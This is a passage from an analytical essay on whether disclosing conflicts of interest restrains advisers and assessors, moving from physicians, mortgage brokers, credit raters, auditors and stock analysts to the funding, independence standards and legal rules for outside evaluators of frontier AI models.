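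But the website may have affected people who never visited it. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, surveyed 1,388 adults who had kept the same doctor, first in September 2014 and again two years later. They compared people in states where the information was new with people in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, where it was already available.

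Average trust in one's own doctor started at 20.5 on a scale from 5 to 25, and fell 0.56 points more where the information was new than where it was not. For trust in the medical profession, which started lower, the difference was 0.35 points. Both differences were small but statistically significant.

Hardly anyone knew whether their own doctor took payments, so the loss of trust must have extended to doctors who took none. Kanter and colleagues suspect that the news coverage was responsible, since it concentrated on the few doctors who received very large sums. The median doctor in the 2015 records received $201. The few respondents who knew their doctor had taken nothing trusted that doctor 1.56 points more than respondents who didn't know either way trusted theirs. Kanter and colleagues suggest that doctors without industry ties should advertise the fact.

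To correct for a conflict of interest, patients have to trust doctors with a conflict less than doctors without one. General suspicion of this kind lowers trust in both equally, so it doesn't make that correction. It may also make patients less willing to follow good advice.

This result is uncertain because only 144 respondents lived in the three comparison states, and anything else that affected trust there between 2014 and 2016 could have produced a difference this small. It is consistent with the hospital experiment, which took place after Open Payments had launched. By then, patients with and without a disclosure in their letter had been exposed to the same news coverage, so the experiment could detect only the added effect of the disclosure. The effect may also fade. The researcher who spoke to BioPharma Dive compared it with campaign contributions, which Americans seem to have become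 used to after disclosure began in the 1970s.

### Borrowers who chose the more expensive loan

Patients mostly ignored what they learned about their doctors' pay. In a mortgage experiment, many borrowers used the disclosed information and made worse choices because of it.

American mortgage brokers earn part of their income from lenders. If a borrower accepts an interest rate above the lender's standard rate, the loan is worth more, and the lender pays the broker a bonus called a yield spread premium. On a $100,000 loan, a rate three-quarters of a percentage point above standard might bring a premium of $2,500. The broker can keep the premium or pass it on to the borrower by charging lower fees. In 2002 the Department of Housing and Urban Development, worried that brokers were keeping the premium, proposed requiring them to disclose it on the form that lists the loan's costs. Lenders who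 dealt directly with borrowers would not have to disclose anything similar, even if they charged the same high rate and made the same profit.

Two economists at the Federal Trade Commission, Lacko and Pappalardo, tested the proposal before it took effect. For *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), they showed more than 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two hypothetical loans and asked which was cheaper and which they would choose. One loan represented a broker's offer and the other a direct lender's, though the forms didn't label them that way. Each person compared the loans twice, once when the broker's loan was cheaper and once when both cost the same.

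The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 103 or 104. One group saw the department's original disclosure of the broker's premium, another saw it in a revised layout, and a third saw the revised layout with wording by the commission's staff. The other two groups saw matching forms without the disclosure.

| | No disclosure (two groups) | Premium disclosed (three groups) |
|---|---|---|
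| **Broker's loan cheaper** | | |
| Correctly identified the cheaper loan | about 90% | 63–72% |
| Chose the cheaper loan | 85–94% | 60–70% |
| Chose the more expensive loan | 0–3% | 16–27% |
| **Both loans cost the same** | | |
| Recognised that they cost the same | 95–99% | 49–57% |
| Said they would take either | 78–83% | 25–30% |

About one in five people who saw the disclosure chose the more expensive loan, compared with almost nobody who didn't see it. When the loans cost the same, around 60% of those who saw the disclosure still picked one, and between three-quarters and nine-tenths of them picked the direct lender's. Moving the disclosure to a second page in the revised version reduced this bias, but much of it remained. Of the people who read the staff's own wording, 27% chose the more expensive loan, compared with 16% for the revised version.

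Many of these borrowers misread what the loans would cost. They were not following an adviser's recommendation, so anchoring on bad advice and fear of giving offence can't explain their mistakes. The broker's form showed a payment that the lender's form didn't, which made the broker's loan look more expensive even when the borrower would pay less. Requiring only some competitors to disclose thus put those competitors at a disadvantage, and borrowers who chose a more expensive loan as a result also lost money. Lacko and Pappalardo argue that if enough borrowers avoided brokers for this reason, weaker competition could raise the price of mortgages for everyone.

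The researchers designed the forms to make the disclosure easy to notice and left out much of the detail found on real forms. Their results therefore apply to borrowers who read the disclosure, which many real borrowers might not do. They calculate that mistakes on this scale could cost borrowers hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but they don't offer this as a forecast. They recommend telling borrowers clearly what a loan costs, warning them that a broker may not be shopping on their behalf, and encouraging them to compare offers.

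The experiment also had no brokers. The department hoped that disclosure would help borrowers bargain for lower fees, and brokers who expected them to bargain might have passed more of the premium on to them before being asked. Because participants saw fixed prices and could not bargain, the experiment measured the confusion that disclosure could cause but could not test whether it would lower prices.

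## Does disclosure restrain assessors paid by the firms they assess?

Patients and borrowers can question the person advising them, but investors who buy a company's bonds usually rely on a credit rating from an agency they have never dealt with. The rating is a published judgement of how likely the company is to repay. The company chooses the agency and pays for the rating, an arrangement called issuer-pays, and investors read the rating for free. An agency that gives a disappointing rating may lose the company's business to a more generous competitor.

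Auditors and stock analysts have similar conflicts. Companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, and many analysts work for banks that hope to earn fees from the companies the analysts cover. Regulators have required published figures on the conflict or the verdicts for all three kinds of assessment, and researchers have used those figures to look for bias.

### Consulting clients and credit ratings

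Rating agencies also sell companies other services, such as advice on managing risk or a private assessment of how a merger would affect their rating. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, quote the chief executive of the rating agency Fitch, who said in 2001, the year before Fitch began selling such assessments, that it had looked at doing so and seen the potential for conflict. An agency that has guaranteed a company a top rating finds it harder to change its mind.

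In 2010 India's securities regulator required rating agencies to publish what they earned each year from ratings and from other services. Agencies also had to publish the share of each company's payments that was for other services, and name any company that supplied 10% or more of their revenue. The rule covered the Indian subsidiaries of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, the three big international agencies.

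Baghai and Becker used these disclosures to test whether agencies favoured companies that bought other services from them. Those companies were rated about three notches higher than others in the same industry (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+). But they also tended to be larger, more profitable and less indebted, so they may have deserved better ratings. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. Their data covered 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015, and 473 of them bought other services at some point.

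On average, an agency that sold a company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher than the company's other agencies did. The gap grew with the amount the company paid. It was about one notch when the agencies disagreed and another agency's rating was just below an important threshold. Indian mutual funds, for example, could not buy bonds rated below BBB-, so a company just under that line had a lot to gain from a slightly higher rating. The one-notch figure is less reliable than the average, because selecting companies that another agency rated low makes the agency that sold them other services look generous by comparison.

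Default rates suggest that the higher ratings weren't justified by anything reassuring the agencies learned while advising companies. Among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services were about one percentage point more likely to default within a year, when the average default rate was 3.8%. The ratings misled investors who trusted them, but Baghai and Becker can't tell whether agencies knowingly favoured their clients or whether companies learned from the consulting work how to look good in the agencies' models.

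All of this happened while the disclosure rule was in force, so publishing the fees did not remove the bias. Disclosure may have reduced it, as Baghai and Becker point out, but nobody can check because the fee data did not exist before the rule.

The disclosures were also hard to use. The rule required percentages instead of amounts, and agencies kept only the latest figures on their websites, so Baghai and Becker had to get older ones from the agencies and an internet archive. An investor who found a company's figure would have learned that its agency had a conflict, but not that such a conflict typically added 0.3 notches to the rating. Financial regulations also ignored the conflict. A bond rated BBB- met the mutual funds' minimum no matter how much its issuer had spent on consulting.

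### When agencies had to publish rejected ratings

Companies can also shop for a better rating by asking several agencies for provisional ratings, then paying for and publishing only the best. From January 2017, the Indian regulator made agencies publish the ratings that companies had turned down. *What Happens When Ratings Shopping is Visible?* (Kallapur, Khizer and colleagues, 2022) compared ratings of 12,094 companies in the three years before and after the change.

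The share of debts rated by only one agency fell slightly, from 85% to 81%. Researchers treat a single rating as a sign that a company may be hiding a worse one. But the share rated by smaller agencies rose from 17% to 27%. Kallapur and colleagues argue that companies found out through informal conversations which agency was likely to be generous and went straight to it, so they had no rejected rating to publish. Ratings rose after the rule, and so did the number of defaults within a year of an investment-grade rating (BBB- or better). Both increases were greater at the smaller agencies.

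This study has no comparison group of companies that were not subject to the rule, so other changes in India after 2017 may explain part of the result. The regulator also introduced several other requirements for agencies at the same time. Still, the move to smaller agencies is consistent with the behavior of Indian insurance agents, who switched to products that didn't require disclosure.

Many users of these ratings may not have wanted them to be accurate. About 95% of the debts in the study were bank loans or similar credit, and banks can set aside less capital against a loan with a high rating, so they have little reason to discount an inflated rating, whatever the agency discloses. Ratings rose less for debts that didn't involve banks, which supports this explanation.

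### Auditors who sold consulting

In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, adopted a rule requiring companies to publish what they paid their auditor for the audit and for other work. Companies published the first figures in early 2001, in the documents they send to shareholders before annual meetings.

*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) compared these figures with two signs that managers had manipulated profits and auditors had let them. One was a profit that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. The other was large discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Both signs were more common at companies that paid their auditor more for non-audit services, and less common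 at companies that paid more for the audit itself.

Other researchers soon disputed the result. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, found that the link with accruals depended on how the analysis adjusted for a company's performance, and found no significant link with meeting forecasts. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to warn that a company might not survive the year.

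The dispute is hard to settle because a company normally has only one auditor. Baghai and Becker could compare two rating agencies' opinions of the same company, but researchers can't see how a second auditor would have judged the same accounts. Companies that buy a lot of consulting may be growing fast or reorganising, and either could produce large accruals even with the most independent auditor. Discretionary accruals are also only an estimate of manipulation, whereas credit ratings can be checked against actual defaults.

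MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that companies with higher non-audit fees than expected tended to do worse than their peers on the stock market on the day they disclosed the fees. Nelson and her colleagues call this "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for the risk of a poorer audit. A company that expects disclosure to lower its share price has a reason to buy consulting from a firm other than its auditor. That would reduce the conflict even if no investor could tell which accounts were wrong. But these studies compared companies after the rule took effect, so they can't show whether disclosing the fees made auditors stricter.

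Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, before it was clear whether disclosure restrained auditors. The act banned auditors from selling several consulting services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and internal auditing. Auditors could still give tax advice if the company's audit committee approved it in advance. Companies continue to publish the fees they pay their auditors, so disclosure now covers the conflicts that the ban left in place.

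The 2016 Money and Banking commentary *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* judged that the limits on auditors seemed to be working so far, and contrasted auditors with rating agencies. Baghai and Becker knew of only one American restriction on agencies' other services, a 2009 rule against rating a product the agency had helped to design. The commentary's verdict on auditors is plausible but hard to test, because the law that set the limits also changed much else about auditing, including who inspects the auditors. The limits also left the basic conflict in place, since the company still pays for the audit.

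### Counting "buy" recommendations

The American disclosure rule for stock analysts covered their firms' recommendations as well as their financial ties. From September 2002, every research report had to show what percentage of the firm's recommendations were to buy, hold or sell, and what share of the companies in each group were the firm's investment banking clients.

These percentages help readers interpret a recommendation, since "buy" means little from a firm that gives nearly every stock that rating. University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004) describes a study of 438,000 recommendations by 463 banks and brokers. Buy recommendations from the firms that issued them least often outperformed those from the firms that issued them most often by about half a percentage point a month. For downgrades, the advice of the firms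 that issued buy recommendations most often was more profitable, by a similar margin.

At the peak in 2000, 74% of recommendations were to buy and 2% were to sell. By the end of June 2003 the figures were 42% and 17%. The sharpest change came in the second half of 2002, when the rule took effect. Buys fell from 60% to 45%, while sells rose from 5% to 14%.

Share prices and the economy had been weakening since 2000, which gave analysts good reasons to recommend fewer shares. The published version of the study, *Buys, holds, and sells* (Barber, Trueman and colleagues, 2006), attributes the decline at least partly to the new rule, and the timing supports this. A firm could also lower its buy percentage just by changing its labels. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that many brokers replaced a five-level scale with a three-level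 one after the reforms. But they also found that optimistic recommendations became more informative as they became rarer, so at least some of the change was real.

### Disclosure or punishment?

The disclosure rule came during a scandal over analysts, whom New York's attorney general had been investigating since 2001. It was part of the 2002 rules, which also tried to separate research from investment banking. In 2003 regulators announced a settlement that punished the largest investment banks, eventually 12 of them, for biased research and required further separation. GAO, the American government's audit office, reviewed the studies of this period and concluded that the settlement and the rules together were associated with better recommendations.

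Because the settlement applied to only some banks, the rules can be studied on their own at the banks it didn't cover. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes a study by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller covering 1998 to 2009. They compared each analyst's recommendation with the median recommendation for the same share, and checked whether analysts were more favourable when the company was a banking client of their employer.

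Before the settlement, analysts at both groups of banks favoured their employers' clients. Afterwards, this bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 punished banks and had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at the other banks, although the industry-wide rules, including the disclosure rule, applied to them too. Their analysts were still more likely to recommend buying a client's shares and less likely to recommend selling them.

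Favouritism could survive even though buy recommendations had become much rarer, because the buy percentage covers every company a firm follows. A firm can lower it by downgrading companies that aren't its clients. Disclosure may have made analysts less optimistic in general without making them treat clients and other companies alike.

The rule also required firms to disclose the share of their buy recommendations that went to banking clients, which investors could have used to look for favouritism. Chen and Chen (2013), in *Brokers’ Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations*, studied reports from 50 large brokers between 2003 and 2011. They found that upgrades to "buy" were less profitable when they came from brokers with a high share of clients, a sign that those recommendations were biased. A high buy percentage mostly reflected brokers choosing to cover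 better companies, and the percentage gradually rose again over the period. Investors did not fully understand what either figure implied.

The share of clients among buy recommendations fell in those years. Disclosure may have contributed, but the settlement, which covered many of the largest brokers, may have too.

Larocque argues that the settlement worked because it raised the expected cost of publishing biased research. It may also have changed whom banks hired or how they trained new analysts. At the punished banks, only analysts who had worked there before the settlement still showed bias. At the other banks, both old and new analysts did. The 12 punished banks were not chosen at random and had received most of the bad publicity, so the study can't separate the effect of the punishment from that of the settlement's stricter rules or the scandal. It does show that the industry-wide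 rules alone were not enough.

In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining requirements, subject to court approval (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). The banks had argued that an industry-wide rule adopted in 2015 made those requirements unnecessary. FindKnowDo's *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement* reports that two SEC directors defended the decision against criticism from Arthur Levitt, a former head of the agency, saying the settlement had always been provisional. Larocque's data end in 2009, too early to show whether the 2015 rule restrains analysts better than earlier rules did.

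### Comparable figures, alternatives and bans

| | What users could see | Could users turn to another assessor? | Limits on the conflict | What happened to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit raters in India | Share of each company's payments that went on other services | Only if the company had hired a second agency | Separate subsidiaries for other services | Favouritism towards consulting clients persisted |
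| American auditors | Audit and other fees, company by company | No, though investors could sell the shares | Ban on several services from 2002 | Disputed |
| American stock analysts | Mix of buy, hold and sell ratings, and the share of clients in each | Usually, for large companies | Separation of research from banking, plus penalties for 12 banks | Fewer buy ratings overall, but favouritism fell sharply only at the punished banks |

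Disclosure seems to have had the most effect when it gave readers a simple figure to compare across assessors. A firm that rates 75% of stocks a buy looks bad next to one that rates 45% a buy, and it can respond at once by issuing fewer buy ratings. A fee is harder to interpret, because readers have to work out how much it affected the verdict. But a comparable figure gives firms a reason to change only the behaviour it measures, and the percentage of buy ratings did not measure favouritism.

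A better figure would show how an assessor's verdicts on its clients differ from other assessors' verdicts on the same companies. Baghai and Becker calculated this for credit ratings, and Larocque and her co-authors for analysts. No investor could realistically do the same for a single bond or share, but a regulator could publish the results for each agency or bank every year. It would need the fee disclosures, which is a good reason to require them even if ordinary readers ignore them. The method also requires several assessors to judge the same companies, so it wouldn't work for auditors.

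Having several assessors to choose from matters less than one might expect. Investors could usually compare several analysts, yet favouritism continued at the banks that escaped punishment. Competition among assessors can make bias worse when the assessed firm chooses the assessor. Companies in the Indian ratings market had that choice, and after 2017 they used it to find generous assessors.

A ban removes the conflict, so users don't have to correct for it. Baghai and Becker suggest limiting or prohibiting agencies' other services or, alternatively, fuller disclosure, though they did not study the side effects of a ban. The evidence that bans work is weaker than their popularity suggests. Nobody has cleanly isolated the effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley ban, and the evidence on analysts supports penalties at least as much as prohibitions, because analysts stayed biased at banks that faced only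 the industry-wide rules on separating research from banking.

Changing who chooses and pays the assessor would address the conflict that all these measures leave in place. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India. The auditors reported factories' pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less, when the auditors were randomly assigned, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had their work checked. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a similar arrangement for AI, citing the rating agencies' failures before the 2008 financial crisis. Developers would have to pay into a common fund, and its administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A developer could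 object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick its own.

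## What do AI evaluators disclose about their funding?

AI evaluators work outside the companies that develop AI. Some are nonprofits, such as METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and SecureBio, which tests models for dangerous capabilities in biology. Others are businesses, and several governments run institutes that do similar work.

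An evaluator usually needs the developer's cooperation, because the developer controls the model. Kalkar and colleagues write that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer either opts in or commissions and pays for them. Paid commissions closely resemble the issuer-pays arrangement for credit ratings. Even an evaluator that charges nothing depends on the developer for access, and often for free use of its models.

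*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. System cards are documents that developers publish with new models to describe their tests and the risks they found. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 by outsiders. The same outside evaluators recur in different developers' cards, and some receive funding from developers they help evaluate. The outside evaluators' funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

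The map counts evaluations, not dollars, so it can't show how much of an evaluator's income depends on one developer. It includes only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so undisclosed payments would make evaluators look more independent than they are. Because it starts from system cards, it leaves out any evaluation that a developer chose not to cite.

### A standard written by evaluators

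Evaluators themselves wrote the most detailed rules on their conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published the AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the nonprofit evaluator founded and chairs the Forum. SecureBio helped write the standard.

Much of the AEF-1 standard concerns evaluators' working conditions, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Evaluators should at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They need enough time and computing power to explore, and they should decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. The standard applies to each evaluation separately, so an organisation could meet it in one project and fail it in the next.

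Under section 2.2, the developer must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and implement a conflict of interest policy. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, with a checklist of specific questions, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors. The section also covers a competitor's shares in the evaluator.

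The AEF-1 standard doesn't stop a developer from paying for its own evaluation. SecureBio follows the standard and charges for some of its work, but it refuses any funding that depends on the results and lists this refusal among the ways it meets the standard. Transluce also allows paid evaluations, under a conflict policy it designed to satisfy section 2.3 of AEF-1.

AEF-1 is therefore strictest about control and relies largely on disclosure for weaker ties. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer could truthfully report that the developer had no say in its work and still have a strong reason to keep that developer happy.

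### Donations, tokens and fees

Transluce publishes unusually exact figures about its funding. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers as organisations and had carried out no paid evaluations. If it does carry out a paid evaluation, it will disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same, including when the developer uses the evaluation to satisfy a regulator.

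Employees of AI developers provide more than a third of Transluce's income. Their donations are not payments from the companies, and Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. But many employees of AI developers own shares in their employer, so a damaging evaluation could make donors poorer, and Transluce might hesitate to upset them. The conflict could also make Transluce too harsh. For example, it receives about five times as much money from the staff of a leading OpenAI competitor as from OpenAI's own staff, which could bias it against OpenAI's models. Its policy requires it to disclose such funding alongside the results.

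Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. Neither a former employee who still owned many shares nor an outside investor would count towards the 32% or the 6%.

Transluce doesn't let people evaluate a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. The organisation itself owns no shares in AI developers.

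METR accepts no funding from frontier AI companies and no donations made or directed by their employees. Funding of this kind makes up more than a third of Transluce's income. METR names many of its supporters, who include charitable foundations, the AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office.

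But METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the units of text that developers use to measure and charge for the use of their models. METR uses the free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It doesn't give their value in its public account of its funding, so readers can't compare this support with a fee or a donation.

Free tokens create a different kind of dependence from cash. In studying who controls the resources used for evaluations, Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own for as long as the funding lasts, but treat credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. A developer that disliked METR's findings couldn't cut off the donations METR receives, but it could stop supplying free tokens or refuse METR access to its next model.

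SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments and does other assessments without funding. It promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding, but it doesn't promise to disclose the amount. SecureBio also shows its reports to developers before publication so that they can identify confidential business information. Developers have no right to remove unfavourable results, and SecureBio says it will indicate whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

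These three nonprofits disclose useful information about their funding, but in forms that are hard to compare. Transluce reports an annual percentage, METR rules out certain donors, and SecureBio includes a statement in each report. To judge which is most independent, a reader would have to weigh a donation from an Anthropic employee against a supply of tokens with no stated price and a payment of costs.

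### FrontierMath

The best-known failure to disclose funding in AI evaluation involved FrontierMath, a benchmark, or set of problems for comparing models, in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, released it in November 2024, when the best models could solve only about 2% of the problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch did not publicly acknowledge until around that time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

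OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding or the access until about the time of the o3 announcement. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath had not known that OpenAI was involved. Besiroglu called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was keeping back a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen so that Epoch could check the results independently.

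To judge the 25% score, readers in December 2024 needed to know that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to the answers. Epoch's contract with OpenAI kept it from disclosing either fact. The access mattered at least as much as the funding, and a rule that covered only payments would not have required Epoch to disclose it. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch made the test easier.

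On its *Support us* page, Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and any agreement with industry about access to data. To keep that promise, Epoch has to refuse contracts like the one it signed for FrontierMath.

Epoch says on the same page that it charges industry partners at least as much as consultants would, to avoid subsidising the partners' work, and puts any profit into its mission, mainly its public research. It also says that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio. Epoch thus discloses an interest in the industry's success that Transluce's policy would partly rule out.

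### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their organisations. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a commitment to give these evaluators the same kind of access as employees to the training, evaluation and deployment of models. Embedded evaluators could learn far more than outsiders who see only a finished model, but they would work alongside the people they assess, on terms the company helped to set. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that the expansion had raised questions about the field's independence.

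On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI researcher, and the heads of several evaluators. The letter asks companies to:

- use evaluators that are independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts
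- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report their disagreements
- allow them to publish their methods and findings, the nature of their access and the terms of their work
- protect them from retaliation
- give them the access that senior employees doing similar work would have.

The letter goes further than AEF-1 on conflicts of interest. It says that AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have "other significant commercial business" with them, and that evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings. The condition on other business resembles the American ban on auditors selling consulting to the companies they audit. A developer could still pay for the evaluation itself. To make this safer, the letter calls for funding arrangements that would ensure evaluators are paid even after an unflattering report, but it doesn't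 specify who should hold or distribute the money.

The signatories cannot enforce the letter's conditions, and companies quickly began choosing their own assessors. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice, and that disputes over publishing findings were already threatening evaluators' independence. A consulting firm may also help its clients buy and install AI products. If Accenture did much of that with Anthropic's models, the partnership would conflict with the letter's condition on other business.

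In November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors, including Goodfire, a company in which Anthropic had invested the year before. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling evaluators' access and independence in the agreement before work starts, so that a developer can't restrict access after a review finds something worrying. It also warns that giving the developer too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the review. It recommends conflict disclosures because they make other sources of bias easier to see and manage. Disclosing only what an embedded evaluator was paid would leave out much of what could influence it.

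### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's twelve members are far less independent than they look. He traces how wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, how the charities fund evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He concludes that this arrangement creates an appearance of independence that the public has little reason to trust, whatever the intentions of the people involved.

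Bak-Coleman (2026) wrote a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, about the gaps in AEF-1 after people involved in the Forum referred him to it. He complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages and 39 references, yet seems to ignore the large body of research on conflicts of interest in other fields. Medical journals' shared policy is about one page long.

AEF-1's employment question covers only whether staff work for the developer or a competitor while working on the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or hoped to join it next month, could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

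He gives three examples. One person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR received credit for work on a report evaluating OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job. A former OpenAI consultant co-wrote a Transluce report assessing GPT-4o, whose system card lists the same person as a contributor.

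The wording Bak-Coleman quotes supports the criticism of the checklist. But the standard as a whole may not permit nondisclosure, because section 2.4 begins with a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, and most people would count job talks with the company under assessment as a potential conflict. METR seems to have read it that way. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is a link to the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR apparently disclosed them even though the answer to the narrower question was no. The case is better evidence of a badly drafted question than of concealment. Disclosure did not remove the evaluator's incentive, and some policies would have taken that person off the project.

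Transluce's policy has a similar gap. At minimum, it excludes staff who currently work for a developer or have a significant financial interest in it. This rule doesn't cover past employment or consulting, but staff must report potential conflicts more generally, and Transluce may exclude them or check their work more closely.

Section 2.2 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors, so Anthropic could in principle control an organisation that assessed OpenAI. Bak-Coleman gives Goodfire as an example. He acknowledges that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the company.

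A competitor's investment gives an evaluator a reason to be too harsh, while a developer's own money gives it a reason to be too lenient. Under American heart specialists' rules for writing treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected. The Forum's September letter partly addresses competitor investment, since it says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, but that wording might still allow a minority stake like Anthropic's.

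Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator, Andy, who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to assess the company. Their father has invested in it, and his charity funds Andy's new organisation. During the assessment, the sister offers Andy a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts. The general duty to disclose would surely cover some of them, but this deliberately absurd example shows how much that duty leaves to the evaluator's own judgement.

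What METR and Transluce publish about their funding supports his complaint that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR names donors without listing their investments. Transluce reports money from developers and their current employees, which leaves out investors who never worked for one. METR refuses donations from AI developers' employees, which addresses the most direct version of the problem, but this doesn't cover donors who made a fortune from AI shares, or still hold them, without having worked for a developer.

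Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. If so, they would no longer profit personally from a favourable evaluation, but outsiders can check this only if somebody publishes the details. However, an investor whose money reaches an evaluator through a charity is connected to its verdict much less directly than a client who pays a fee. Bak-Coleman's maps show that these connections exist, but not that they have changed any findings.

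He argues that perception matters too, and quotes METR's own policy in support. Under that policy, METR should imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a more demanding test than a checklist of current jobs and shares, but METR has to guess the outsider's answer, and people tend to underestimate how much a conflict affects them.

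**Future access.** Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. This is probably the hardest gap to close. Every evaluator that relies on a developer's permission has this conflict, even one that takes no money, so disclosing it wouldn't help readers tell evaluators apart. The signatories of the September letter ask companies not to retaliate, but a company that chose another evaluator next time would be hard to accuse of retaliating.

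### What the law requires

AEF-1 is voluntary. Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and the European Union is working out how to judge evaluators' independence. These measures mostly restrict conflicts of interest rather than require evaluators to disclose them to the public.

| | Disclosure of funding | Who receives it | Limits on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently none | – | No financial interest between auditor and developer, and no pay that depends on results |
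| California SB 813 | Yearly report of relevant changes in funding | A state agency and the Legislature | No pay that depends on results, and no operational or management dependence on the assessed party |
| EU proposal | Evaluators scored on financial independence | The AI Office | Freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence |

Illinois has the strongest requirement. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the results.

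The law allows the fee, so "financial interest" must mean something else, such as owning shares. Anthropic presumably couldn't hire Goodfire for this audit while holding a stake in Goodfire, but OpenAI might be able to. It is also unclear whether the ban would cover a nonprofit that relied on donations from a developer's employees, because the employees are not the developer.

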